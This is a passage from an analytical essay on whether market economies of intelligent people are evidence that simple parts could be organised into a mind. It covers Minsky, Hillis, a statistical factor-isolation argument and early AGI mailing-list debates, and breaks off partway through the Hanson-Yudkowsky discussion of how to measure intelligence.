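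They also found that the modules couldn't be kept very separate. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) quotes Minsky recalling that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and needed knowledge of what kinds of objects it was likely to see. Seeing depended on information from outside the vision system. Minsky concluded that only a society of different processes could suffice.

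The robot does support the existence claim for one small ability. Its program, like every computer program, is made of instructions such as adding or comparing two numbers, and none of these instructions can stack blocks by itself. But programs that don't work are made of the same kinds of instructions. A program that stacks blocks differs from one that drops them in how its instructions are arranged, and a group of very able people spent years working out the arrangement for this robot.

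In *Components and Connections*, Minsky says that nobody could predict what Builder does from a list of its agents without also knowing which agents work for which. He expected that the hardest part of explaining the brain would be finding out how its billions of cells are organised. The links between agents matter more when the agents are simple, because two agents that each do very little have hardly anything in common to communicate about. One of Minsky's solutions was the K-line, a connection that forms when a group of agents has solved a problem and later switches the same group on again. The connection stores the information about which agents can help with what, so an agent can use a K-line without understanding the agents at the other end.

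Minsky also gave the managers a lot to do. According to what he called Papert's Principle, some of the most important steps in mental growth come from finding new ways to administer skills one already has. He also proposed that when two agents disagree, their manager should bring in another agent with a different point of view, which might make the conflict disappear. This is sensible advice for a human manager, who can judge which point of view would help. Until someone breaks that judgement down into simpler steps, Minsky's manager may, like the person hidden in the chess machine, be supplying the intelligence that the theory is supposed to explain.

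Minsky can fairly move the work into links and managers, since these could be mindless too. But the network of links may then be as complicated as the mind it explains, which would make the existence claim true and the sufficiency claim false. According to Singh, Minsky wasn't looking for a basic principle from which thinking would follow, and by 2003 few people had tried to implement much of the theory. Minsky's book is therefore a detailed but largely untested proposal about how a mind might work.

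### Hoping the arrangement will look after itself

*Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) considers whether simple parts could arrange themselves, which would avoid the difficulty of designing the arrangement. Daniel Hillis had practical reasons to ask what many simple parts could do, because he had designed the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors. Water molecules follow simple rules and form snowflakes and whirlpools. Perhaps a large enough network of artificial neurons would likewise begin to think.

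Hillis called emergent intelligence "a seductive idea", because it would let engineers build an intelligence without first understanding one. But he thought it gave them no guidance on which parts to use, how to connect them or why the result would work. He suspected that the idea was popular partly because this vagueness let people believe that the brain obeys physical laws and still hold that nobody could ever explain thought.

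Hillis thought that even a little understanding could help a great deal, and gave two examples. In the first, programmers reproduce turbulence in a fluid with imaginary particles that all move at the same speed on a hexagonal grid and bounce off each other like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, but the simulation reproduces the whirlpools accurately because it conserves energy and the number of particles. However, physicists who already knew a lot about fluids had chosen which features to keep. The second example came from Hillis's own work. He let hundreds of thousands of small programs compete at sorting numbers, and bred the best of them for tens of thousands of generations. This produced very efficient sorting programs that he couldn't explain in detail. If the experiment had failed, he wrote, he would have had "very little idea about how to fix it".

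The second example is stronger evidence that ability can come from simple parts and simple rules, because no programmer arranged the winning programs. But success at sorting is easy to test. A computer can quickly check whether a list is in order and give partial credit for one that is nearly so. General intelligence has no test that is as quick and complete, so the method may not extend that far.

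Hillis presented his own guess about minds as a story rather than a theory. In it, some apes copied each other's cries, or "songs". The catchiest songs spread, and some came to fit particular moods or activities, so an ape who listened closely could learn that another had found food or was about to attack. Apes then evolved bigger brains to hold more songs, and the songs developed into knowledge and ways of thinking. The story led him to expect that an emergent system wouldn't be intelligent by itself, but would only provide a base on which intelligence could develop. People would still have to teach it human knowledge, much as they teach a child. He estimated the amount at about a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred.

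If that is right, even a very simple combination mechanism would be only part of the explanation, and the rest would be what earlier minds had worked out and passed on. Language models fit this description quite well, since they learn from a huge amount of human writing.

### Modules and markets

A modular system can be coordinated by markets or by authority. In the blog post *Simon on Hierarchy*, the economist Foss (2006) complains that Simon raised hierarchy above markets, citing the 1962 paper and Simon's later work on firms. But Joe Mahoney, in a comment under the post, correctly points out that the 1962 paper doesn't address whether markets or authority should coordinate the subsystems. Simon said he was using "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, with or without a boss. Hora could make all his units himself or buy them from a dozen suppliers, and the arithmetic about interruptions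 would be the same.

In practice, a designed system and a market differ in who assigns the work. In the block-stacking example, Add always calls Find because Minsky designed it that way. If a better block-finder became available, somebody would have to rewire Add to use it. In a market, the new block-finder could offer its services for less. This flexibility is the appeal of the software markets that Miller and Drexler proposed in *Markets and Computation*, where programs allocate resources by local bargaining. But it requires each program to be able to make and judge offers, which Find never has to do.

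Someone also has to design the interfaces, the forms in which parts pass messages to each other. Markets seem to have an advantage here because a price is about the simplest message there is, but a price can't convey where the block is. Singh reports that Minsky and Papert thought most messages between agents were too complicated to pass around like currency. In *Magnitude and Marketplace*, though, Minsky suggests that agencies could use some quantity as a currency to keep account of their dealings, and that they need one more than people do because an agency understands even less of what the others want. He suspected that the pleasure of success might be such a currency. The section doesn't specify who would pay whom, or how much, so it doesn't describe a full market. It does suggest a sensible division of labour, in which something like prices would allocate time and energy, and richer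 connections would carry the information that agents need to do their jobs.

The two differ most in how they handle errors. The MIT robot had programs to check each step. Minsky also imagined agents called censors, which block a line of thought before it leads to a known mistake, and a "B-brain" that watches the rest of the mind for signs that it is stuck in a loop. Such checks can catch a mistake early and show where it happened, but only if the designer or the system's past experience has supplied some idea of what the mistake looks like. A market needs much less knowledge of this kind. A customer can stop buying bad pencils without knowing which factory ruined the graphite, and the losses will eventually reach someone who has to find out.

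Markets can also correct a bad choice of modules, a mistake that would ruin Hora. Firms merge, split up and stop making things they could buy more cheaply. Builder has no mechanism for detecting that See and Find should be one agent. In a real economy, however, the people who decide to merge two firms have usually thought about why the old boundary was bad, while a market made of small programs would have to find better boundaries by trial and error.

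## The objection that an economy's parts are already intelligent

Firms correct their mistakes largely because the people in them can think about what went wrong. The same ability was at work when the canner thought of glass and when the boy tied a string to the valve. The factor-isolation objection starts from this fact, and we can set it out as an argument:

1. The components of every real economy are people, who have general intelligence before any market or firm organises them.
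2. What an economy achieves depends both on how able its people are and on how they work together.
3. To learn what a combination mechanism does for simple components, we have to see it at work on simple components, or else know how its effect changes with the ability of the components.
4. No real economy consists of simple components, and economies of people don't show how the effect would change if the people were much less able.
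5. So the success of real economies doesn't show what the same mechanism would do for simple components.

The objection applies to recent claims as much as to old ones. The economist Glen Weyl says in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence already surrounds us in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. All of these consist of people, although they can do things that no single person can. Miller and Drexler's plan for software markets has a similar difficulty, because the abstract in *The Agoric Papers* predicts increasingly intelligent behaviour from interactions among "software entities and people". Even if the plan worked, we would still have to find out how much the people had contributed.

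### The missing cell

Someone who wants to know whether a fertiliser works on sandy soil has to try it on sandy soil. Good harvests on clay don't show that it will, because the fertiliser may work only in soil that holds water. A complete experiment needs all four combinations of the two factors, with and without fertiliser on both sandy soil and clay.

An argument from economies to minds also involves two factors, the ability of the parts and the way they are organised. Suppose we could give each combination a score for what it achieves. These scores are invented:

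| | Working alone | Organised |
|---|---|---|
| Simple parts | 2 | ? |
| Clever parts | 20 | 100 |

Organisation raises the score of the clever parts by 80 points, or five times. What it would do for the simple parts depends on how it works:

- If it adds a fixed amount, the missing score is 2 + 80 = 82.
- If it multiplies, the missing score is 2 × 5 = 10.
- If it helps only parts that can already understand a contract, the missing score is 2.

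All three possibilities fit the known scores perfectly, so measuring the 20 and the 100 more carefully would not help us choose between them. Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. If *x* is the missing score, the size of the interaction is

(100 − 20) − (*x* − 2)

This is 0 if *x* is 82, 72 if *x* is 10, and 80 if *x* is 2.

The missing score could also lie outside this range. Small programs might waste time haggling and score below 2. They might also gain more than people do, since people put a lot of effort into cheating each other and guarding against it, and a small program may be unable to cheat. The gain can't be the same for every kind of part, because a thousand stones would gain nothing from contract law. A small program can do more than a stone, but we can't infer from the stones how much more it would gain.

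Real economies never fill the missing cell. Even clever parts working alone are hard to observe, because people have always lived in groups. Smith's untrained man, making perhaps one pin a day, still uses wire and tools that other people made. The Moscow suit factory compared two ways of organising clever people, so both of its results belong in the bottom row. Brains and ant colonies consist of simple parts that work together, but nobody has shown that anything like contracts and prices coordinates them, so they can't be used to fill the cell either.

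### Confounding, interaction and circularity

Critics who point out that an economy's parts are intelligent may be making any of three complaints, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

One complaint is that the analogy confounds organisation with the ability of the parts. Someone may compare what a mindless part can do with what an economy can do and credit organisation with the whole difference. In the table, this means comparing the 2 with the 100 and attributing all 98 points to organisation, although the ability of the parts has changed as well. A better experiment would remove this fault in the comparison.

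The complaint about interaction is a hypothesis that organisation helps able parts much more than simple ones. For example, a contract to deliver cedar in March is useless to a component that cannot represent March. The fact that people are intelligent isn't enough to support this hypothesis, which needs separate evidence. It may also hold for some mechanisms and not others. People have to understand a debt and decide to pay it, or a court has to make them, but a computer can move a payment from one program to another automatically. An engineer can therefore remove some of the demands that real markets make on their members, though nobody knows in advance how many can be removed before the market stops being useful.

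The third complaint is that the explanation is circular. The parts of an economy are people, who are already intelligent, and Minsky warns in the *Prologue* that a theory of the mind that relies on intelligent parts has only "gone around in a circle".

The philosopher Elliott Sober thought this warning needed a better defence than it usually gets. In *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (1982), he imagines surgeons opening a man's head and finding a panel of intelligent little men between his senses and his muscles. The panel would explain very well how he avoids walking into walls and keeps up a clever conversation, but not what seeing or conversing is, because we could ask the same question about the little men. Sober concludes that clever parts can explain particular events but not the nature of an ability they share with the whole. By this standard, the intelligence of loggers and millers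 explains well how a particular pencil came to exist, but it can't explain intelligence.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, pointing out that other sciences often attribute the same capacity to the parts as to the whole. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody objects to this explanation, because physicists have equations that define what counts as vibrating. Figdor thinks psychology is getting such equations too. In 1981 the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of how an animal learns to predict rewards, and suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons. Twenty years later, other researchers used the model in a simulation of real neural activity. If the same equations describe prediction in a dog and in a small part of the dog's brain, it is meaningful to say that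 both predict.

Sober and Figdor give good reasons not to dismiss every theory with intelligent parts. Someone who wants to get more out of components that are already capable can learn from an economy of people without circularity. But an example that begins with intelligent components can't support the sufficiency claim, however well we understand intelligence.

### Growth without better brains

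History may provide a test of this objection. Human brains have changed little in the last ten thousand years, while economic output has grown enormously. Something other than changes in the brain must explain the growth, and the way people organise themselves is an obvious candidate.

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas take a similar view. Meyer's *The Intelligence Explosion* summarises their argument that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Language let people pass on what they knew, so no generation had to start again. Writing, law and bureaucracy then kept knowledge in institutions that outlived their members. On this view, the system in which a Sumerian kept accounts of grain understood macroeconomics, even though he didn't. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* includes François Chollet's summary of his own position, which is that most human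 intelligence is in our civilisation rather than our brains.

This is the best of the replies because it holds one thing fixed. It refutes the view that good brains are enough to produce a modern economy. But as organisation changed, people also accumulated knowledge and tools, and the population grew greatly. We can learn from history how much output per person has risen, but not how much of the rise is due to organisation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that output per person has risen fiftyfold. If better knowledge and tools alone would have raised it 25-fold, organisation has only doubled it. If they would have raised it fivefold, organisation accounts for a factor of ten.

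There may be no correct way to divide the credit, because each factor depends on the others. Nobody can run a company with thousands of shareholders without writing and arithmetic, and a village that trades with nobody can't support a full-time toolmaker. The economist Robin Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that most small improvements come from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. He took the same view of computer tools in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If Hanson is right, a large part of what an economy accumulates is what intelligent people noticed while doing their jobs. Organisation spreads their ideas and keeps them in use, but people have to come up with them first.

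A baby born today has much the same brain as one born ten thousand years ago, but an adult who can read, do long division and follow a diagram can do more, even alone, than one who can't. If we count these skills as part of the component, culture has improved the components as well as the connections between them.

Every one of these societies consisted of human beings. Ten thousand years of history show that organisation and culture can do a great deal for people, but even if we could separate all these influences, that history would not show what different kinds of organisation can do for simple parts.

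### What very simple models reproduce

The mathematician John Allen Paulos, writing about evolution, offered a reply that would fill the missing cell if it were right. In *The Mousetrap*, Paulos (2005) observes that ball bearings and computer chips turn up in the factories that need them, and candy bars in the shops, although nobody designed the whole system. He finds it odd that many people who accept this still insist that complex organisms need a designer. Several readers objected that people are intelligent and molecules are not. In *Addendum to Complexity and Intelligent Design*, Paulos answers that models with very simple rules, such as Stephen Wolfram's, produce "the same sorts of complexity we see in real economies".

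In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram models a market as a row of cells. Each cell stands for a trader, and its colour shows whether the trader is buying or selling. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's colour based on what its two neighbours did on the step before. The model has no real price, so in its place Wolfram uses a running total of the difference between the numbers of buyers and sellers. If sixty of a hundred traders buy and forty sell, the total moves by twenty. The cells show some regular patches, but the running total looks in many respects random, rather like a chart of share prices.

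So the model reproduces one feature of an economy, irregular movement in something like a price. Later work in the same tradition has a similar aim. *A New Kind of Finance* (2012) credits Wolfram's approach with a minimal model of financial complexity. In *On Deep-Fake Stock Prices and Why Investor Behavior Might Not Matter*, Vâlsan, Druică and Eisenstat (2022) let 32 agents with very simple rules buy, sell or hold a single asset. Paulos, however, was impressed by how real economies get ball bearings to factories, and Wolfram's model does not represent the production of ball bearings or shortages of them at factories.

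A jagged line is also easy to produce. Anyone can draw one by tossing a coin a thousand times and plotting the running count of heads minus tails. A line of this kind is therefore no evidence that the system behind it can solve problems. This doesn't make Wolfram's model pointless, because he wanted to know whether a market could generate randomness from its own workings, without news from outside.

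Wolfram says that a realistic version of his model would need rules at least as complicated as those of a trading program, though he doubts that this would make a crucial difference to overall behaviour. In his notes he calls the model an ultimate idealisation and says that he has never found his attempts to build minimal models of markets very satisfactory. The notes also contain a better argument for Paulos, which is that simple programs have never seemed to be at much of a disadvantage in trading competitions between programmers. This suggests that trading itself may need little intelligence. Experiments with zero-intelligence traders, which make random offers, test this more directly by checking whether goods reach the buyers who value them most.

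### Results that nobody intends

Another reply is that people in a market neither intend nor understand the overall result, so their intelligence can't explain it. Members of an email list about evolution argued over this in November 1996, under the subject line *Economic irreducible complexity*. The biochemist Michael Behe had called a system irreducibly complex if it stops working when any of its parts is missing, and had argued that such systems in living cells point to a designer. Gordon Simons (1996) quotes Glenn Morton's answer that the world economy is irreducibly complex too, and that no single designer planned it. Morton gave the example of computer memory. As he understood it, only two factories in the world made the chips, and prices had soared when one burned down.

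Chuck Warman objected that an economy needs intelligent input, and that it doesn't matter whether it comes from inside or outside the system. Brian Harper (1996) asked how the agents' intelligence could account for the behaviour of the whole economy if the agents weren't aware of their effects on it. Bill Hamilton (1996) added that agents who attend only to what is near them can look amazingly well coordinated, as simulations of flocking birds had shown.

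People's intelligence can contribute to a result they don't intend, which answers Harper's question. The people on a crowded bridge don't intend to make it sag, and may not know that it is sagging, but their weight still explains why it does. Similarly, a canner who switches to glass isn't trying to save tin for strangers, but the saving still depends on his having worked out that glass would do. To find out whether intelligence contributes to a result, we have to ask what would happen if the people had less of it, whatever they intended.

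Harper wanted to rule out the possibility that the agents had designed the economy as a whole, and he was right that their ignorance of the whole is good evidence against it. Warman was right that the economy's intelligence could come from inside it. These positions are compatible, because a system that nobody designed may still contain many things that people designed. The Christian Apologetics Alliance (2017) made this point in a later dispute, saying that every product in a free market has its designers even without a central planner. The blog Consulting by RPM (2015) warns against assuming that somebody must have designed an order as complex as a monetary economy, but grants that one could credit that order to the combined intelligence of everyone in the market.

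David Bowman (1996) gave a bolder answer on the same day as Harper. He said that, for the most part, we can model an economy as populations of automata that follow a few simple rules, and treat irrational behaviour, wars, crop failures and new inventions as random noise, like mutations. Bowman admitted that such models often get the details wrong, but he thought they capture the main forces, so we can understand how an economy works without considering the supposed intelligence of its actors. When someone objected in 1998 that the world economy contains "zillions of intelligent interventions", Morton (1998) wrote a reply, and the next day reposted Bowman's message as a better rebuttal than his own.

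Bowman's most important rule is that each agent tries to make itself as well off as it can with the limited information it has. The rule is short, but following it can take all the intelligence a person has. A manufacturer who wants to make the most profitable pencil possible has to choose the wood, the glue and the machines, and may have to invent some of them. An economist can keep the model simple by assuming that the manufacturer succeeds and leaving out the difficult work of figuring out how.

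Treating inventions as noise has a similar effect. It may be good enough for predicting how an economy will react to an invention once it exists. But if the changes people made to steam engines had been random, most would have made the engines worse. Random changes can still produce good designs, as they do in natural selection, but usually only after a very large number of failures. Bowman doesn't estimate how rich an economy would become if it had to find all its inventions this way.

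Steven Dutch, a geologist, makes a related argument in *Economy, Evolution, and Intelligent Design*. He says that people's tastes and circumstances vary so much that their individual decisions are statistically almost random. For example, a shopper who usually goes to the market down the hill goes uphill today because the lower road is muddy. This may look like chance to a statistician counting customers, but it is a sensible decision, because the shopper has noticed the mud, compared the two trips and changed her plan. Accidents of this kind also tend to cancel out across thousands of shoppers. The shoppers' judgement would show in whatever they have in common, such as avoiding bad bargains, because that remains after the accidents cancel.

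### Work that needs little thought

The objection's first premise is a little too strong, because real economies do have some simple components. The behavior that shoppers share may sometimes be very simple, such as buying fewer peas when peas cost more. Some jobs are also simple. A man who straightened wire all day in Smith's pin workshop hardly had to think about it, and Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* points out that many industries have already replaced workers with robots.

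Replacing a worker with a machine is a small experiment that tests whether the job needs general intelligence. It puts a simpler component in one place and leaves most of the organisation as it was. If a pin factory still makes as many pins as before, the job didn't need general intelligence.

These experiments have two weaknesses, though. Engineers choose jobs they already know how to mechanise, and then they and the repair staff do the thinking that the worker used to do when the wire jammed. The machine also joins an economy that is still full of people. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 95 of every 100 jobs need no thought. The economy still might not run without the other five, which may include deciding what the 95 should be. AI agents can now do many jobs that require thought, but an agent that can do a programmer's work for a day isn't a simple component. An economy that replaced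 all its people with such agents would still belong in the bottom row of the table.

If Dennett is right that neurons compete with each other, the brain may already be an economy of unthinking parts. He contrasts neurons with the circuits of an ordinary computer, which all get the power they need, and with most other cells in the body, which he suspects live like willing slaves. If competition between neurons makes the brain work, then the brain is the missing example of a highly intelligent economy with unthinking parts. The evidence for that would have to come from studying neurons, and economic writing about pencils would not strengthen it.

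### The inference and the claim

A little probability theory shows how much support is left. Let *H* be the hypothesis that organising simple components as an economy organises people would make them intelligent, and let *E* be the fact that economies of people succeed. Learning *E* should change the odds we give to *H* as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E* given not-*H*)

People can already make offers and judge them, so they would probably have built successful economies whether or not *H* is true. The probability of successful economies is therefore nearly the same in both cases. If it were, say, 0.95 if *H* is true and 0.90 if *H* is false, the ratio would be about 1.06, and someone who had thought *H* 10% likely would now think it about 10.5% likely. The ratio may well be slightly above 1, because a mechanism that could make mindless parts intelligent would presumably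 be useful to people too. But the change is far too small to justify how heavily writers have relied on the analogy.

By the same calculation, a ratio close to 1 also gives us no reason to think *H* less likely. Someone who decides that small programs can't become intelligent by trading, just because real traders are people, has assumed a value of 2 for a cell that nobody has examined. The existence claim doesn't depend on economies, since brains support it. The copying claim is stronger when the components are already capable, because results from the bottom row may then apply to them. For simple components, someone has to build the economy and measure what it can do, as Baum did with a learning program called the Hayek machine.

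## How early AGI discussions disputed the analogies

People who hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) were arguing about economies and minds by email long before they could test much of what they said. Their oldest mailing list, Extropians, started in 1991 and grew out of a magazine about life extension, machine intelligence and space exploration. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, later founded the SL4 list to discuss machines more intelligent than people. The AGI list was mainly for people trying to build such machines, including Ben Goertzel. Hanson and Yudkowsky also wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where in October 2008 they had their most detailed exchange about whether economics can help to define intelligence.

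### The same people, cooperating more

In September 1996 members of the Extropians list discussed whether machines that could improve their own intelligence would do so explosively. Hanson thought humanity had been doing something similar for a long time, because research improves education and education improves research. Eugene Leitl (1996), in *Darwinian Extropy*, accepted this, but pointed out that "the intelligence of the atomic agents has remained a virtual constant". By atomic agents he meant individual people, and he said that only the degree of cooperation among them had increased.

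Leitl came close to the factor-isolation objection, but his argument was about parts that become more intelligent. He thought the history of people of roughly constant ability was a poor guide to a future in which both the number of agents and their intelligence could grow within weeks or months. The objection itself is that this history is a poor guide to parts much less able than people. Others in these discussions came close to the objection with different arguments, but there is no clear first statement of it.

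Hanson (1996), in *What is Intelligence?*, replied the same day by asking where intelligence resides. People say that speeding up a brain or giving it better concepts leaves its intelligence the same and only makes it faster or more knowledgeable. Hanson suspected that there might not be much left once speed and knowledge had been set aside. Two days later he named three obvious contributors to the intelligence of the world economy: population size, the raw speed of human brains, and knowledge, including the knowledge built into tools. He doubted that "high level organizational issues" mattered much.

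This list weakens the case for using the economy as evidence of the power of organisation. Two of the three items, brain speed and knowledge, are largely properties of the components, and the third is the number of components. Hanson probably took ordinary trade and research for granted and had more ambitious reforms in mind when he wrote of organisation. Even so, Hanson, the economist in the argument, attributed the economy's intelligence mostly to the people in it.

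In October Hanson asked why, if cleverer researchers would speed up progress in computing, a company couldn't get the same effect by hiring more researchers, or better-informed ones. This matters for building intelligence from simple components because, if numbers can always replace ability, a large enough crowd of dull components will match a few bright ones. His evidence was that modest differences in IQ among researchers seemed to make little difference to the rate of progress. That is some reason to think that a hundred good engineers can replace ninety slightly better ones, but almost no reason to think that a million people who can't do algebra could replace them.

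### Chislenko's hyper-economy

The thread that came nearest to a plan for an economic mind began in November 1997, when Alexander Chislenko asked the Extropians for comments on *Some thoughts on multi-agent systems and "hyper-economy"* (1997). He wanted to classify systems of semi-independent parts by how they work rather than by what they are made of. A communist economy, for example, may resemble a single organism because its parts follow central orders, while an economy based on contracts looks more like a forest. His criteria included the methods of control, the ways agents form stable groups, and the "diversity and intelligence of agents". He therefore treated the ability of the parts and their organisation as separate variables, but he didn't ask how much each contributes.

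He also saw that programs differ from people economically. A person can translate an article or mend an appliance much more easily than teach someone else to do it, whereas a computer only has to copy a program. Distance also hardly matters to programs, so they gain no advantage from a good location. The LessWrong essay on the two halves of the brain later gave easy copying as a reason why an AI wouldn't need internal trade. Chislenko drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He imagined a future intelligence as a collection of highly specialised tools, joined by fast connections and limited contracts, in which several "personalities" could share the same parts, as people might share a car.

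His main proposal was to add a second kind of signal to prices. A price tells everyone roughly what a thing is worth in general, but it can't tell a particular buyer what the thing would be worth to them. A cinema ticket costs the same for someone who loves horror films and someone who will have to leave after ten minutes. Chislenko suggested replacing the single number with a table of values, which we can write as

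*v*(*x*, *P*, *A*)

where *x* is the object, *P* the purpose it would serve and *A* the agent making the estimate. He expected the first uses to be in recommendations and targeted advertising, which was a good forecast. He also hoped that such systems would eventually turn into something between an economy, a community and a distributed artificial intelligence, with an "emerging self-awareness". He gave no mechanism for this last step, and a very good film recommender is still a long way from being able to solve new problems.

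Mitchell Porter, who answered first, thought Chislenko needed a general theory of such systems, starting with a list of all the elementary functions and the "rules of combination" by which simple systems make more complex ones. Porter noted that the theory of computation does some of this, but leaves out functions with a physical side, such as producing energy. He mentioned a book in which James Miller claims that every living system must contain, or have access to, at least 19 types of subsystem. Porter was right to ask for such a theory, because nobody can say whether the parts or the rules are simple until someone has listed them.

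Mark Crosby was more interested in prices. He quoted an essay on Hayek's psychology that finds it remarkable how little explicit knowledge an agent needs to react appropriately to changes around it. Crosby wanted software agents to learn about each other in a similar way, from many small signals, so that nobody would have to rate millions of websites. He thought payments could serve as ratings, and said he would gladly pay a few cents or a dollar for a useful recommendation. His agents would learn what was good from what people chose to read and buy, so people would again supply the judgement. In *Multi-agent systems/hyper-economy*, Ust (1997) suggested that existing economic theories might help with Porter's rules of combination. None of the three objected that the agents in every known economy are people.

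### Analogy on trial

The following September, Hanson asked Yudkowsky how he had reached his conclusions about self-improving AI, "if not by analogy with other intelligence growth processes". Hanson's own analogy was with the world economy. He said that people today are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago by a six-year-old's idea of intelligence, which is how many things someone knows and can do. In his view, much of this intelligence was in social organisation, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts he had expressed two years earlier. He added that individual intelligence had also risen, even on measures meant to exclude social supports.

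Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, answered that this was no time for reasoning by analogy. He based his conclusions on a design, writing, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He argued that in economies and evolution, A improves B and perhaps B improves A, whereas a mind that rewrites itself has a different structure, in which C improves C.

The distinction is fair, but Yudkowsky had no working system to draw on, so his design couldn't yet serve as evidence. He also used analogies himself. In the same message, he compared a successful AI to the rise of the Cro-Magnons and supported his expectation of sudden breakthroughs with examples from the history of AI programs. His real disagreement with Hanson was about which past cases shared the relevant causes with the new one, and neither could settle that by arguing for or against analogy.

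### Many principles or one

Yudkowsky (2002) wrote the long paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* for a collection that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. It describes general intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised, interdependent processes and divides it into five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each level is built from the one below and does a different kind of work. In Yudkowsky's view, intelligence reflects a complex set of principles, and it is a mistake to look for a single simple process behind it.

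If Yudkowsky is right, the sufficiency claim is false, but the existence claim is true, since nobody thinks that a line of code is intelligent. The mind he describes is also unlike a market. A pencil factory can change suppliers because one mill's cedar is much like another's. But if vision and concepts have developed to fit each other, there may be no other set of concepts that would work with a given mind's vision.

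The opposite view reached the AGI list through Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002). One member summarised Wolfram's principle that almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is equivalent to a universal computer, a machine that can run any program given enough time and memory. Some of these systems have extremely simple rules, which might suggest that intelligence needs only simple rules too.

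Goertzel thought the principle was probably true but unhelpful. Two universal computers can run the same programs yet differ enormously in what they can do with a fixed amount of time and memory, and real intelligence always has to work within such limits. Without limits, he said, AI is a trivial problem. A person with a pencil and enough paper is also a universal computer, and could in principle run a chess program by hand. But if the program needed a billion operations to choose a move, and the person did one every second without sleeping, the move would take about 32 years.

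Goertzel also doubted that experimenting with very simple systems would teach anyone much about AGI, because the patterns that a row of coloured cells produces easily differ from those that a mind with many components produces easily. His reply doesn't affect the existence claim, but it removes one argument for the sufficiency claim. A proof that simple rules can compute anything doesn't show that they can compute anything useful within a realistic budget.

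### Loosemore and the gliders

The longest argument about simple parts took place on SL4, where Richard Loosemore argued that engineers can't count on getting the overall behaviour they want by choosing sensible local rules. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) considers systems of many nearly identical, fairly simple elements that exchange messages and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically, and some get stuck in one state soon after starting. A few show orderly patterns that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules.

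Loosemore's main example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell in its grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some small groups of live cells, called gliders, move across the grid, although none of the rules is about movement. Loosemore thought no equation would ever let anyone derive all the regular patterns from these rules.

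Loosemore used this against people like Yudkowsky, who hoped to build a mind on the principles of probability theory. They wanted the whole system to reason well, so they gave it parts that followed the rules of good reasoning. Loosemore compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit at first and then stop fitting. In the message Loosemore was answering, Yudkowsky had already said that he used probability theory to measure how well a mind works, much as an engineer measures lift, and that measuring lift is different from knowing how to build an aeroplane. Loosemore also insisted on the difference between a description of a system and the mechanism inside it, so they were closer on this point than their tone suggested.

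Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, repeated the argument with some concessions. He allowed that a mind built on probability theory might turn out not to be complex in his sense, and he firmly denied that his argument made AGI impossible. In October 2007 he gave a clearer version on the AGI list. He imagined Conway starting with a list of the patterns he wanted and then having to find rules that would produce them. Newton could work back from the shape of the planets' orbits to the law of gravity because a short piece of mathematics connects the two, but Conway would have had no such mathematics. Another member argued that running many simulations and looking for patterns is a way of predicting them. Loosemore answered that this would not help someone starting from the patterns.

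Loosemore was right that designing such rules by insight is usually hopeless, but he underestimated search. Hillis had already produced his sorting programs by testing and selection. Training a neural network also starts from the desired behaviour, and adjusts the network's numbers step by step to bring its behaviour closer. Neither method needs a short formula that connects the rules to the result, but both need a way to score partial success. The difficulty Loosemore found in deriving the rules therefore shifts to deciding what to reward.

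Loosemore's argument has mixed consequences for the comparison with economies. If small changes to local rules can alter everything, replacing people with programs might ruin whatever made the economy work. But he also reported that the same overall patterns recur in systems with very different local rules, and he thought that a national economy and a brain behave alike in some ways. This would help the analogy if problem solving were one of the recurring patterns, but he didn't show that it was.

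In the same exchange, Loosemore warned against confusing systems that are intelligent, such as people, with "collections of interacting intelligences", such as societies. He was objecting to Yudkowsky's advice that AI researchers should study evolution, which he thought was as pointless as studying every glider to understand a computer. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and human thought are both powerful ways of finding solutions, and that someone who has studied only one won't realise how different such methods can be. Loosemore's distinction between levels would have made a good start to the factor-isolation objection, but he used it only to argue about what people should study.

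Around 2008, Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, proposed a much more literal economy on the AGI list, a distributed AGI made up of narrow specialists that trade messages. Each specialist would answer the messages it understood and pass the others on to specialists more likely to understand them. The design is attractive because no part has to know very much, but sending a question to the right specialist takes some understanding of the question. Someone who asks why a loaf collapsed may need an expert on yeast, ovens or altitude, and the specialist that decides between them is doing much of the diagnosis. The network also needs a way to handle problems that no existing specialist covers. If people write a new specialist each time, part of the network's general intelligence still comes from them.

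### How smart is a human economy?

By October 2008 Yudkowsky was defining intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, which roughly means the ability to hit small targets in many different fields without using too many resources. If there are *S* possible outcomes, and only *G* of them are at least as good as the one a system achieves, its optimisation power is

log₂(*S*/*G*) bits

Hanson accepted that one might measure output in this way, but objected to Yudkowsky's idea of dividing it by the resources used. He proposed the economist's production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features:

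*Y* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

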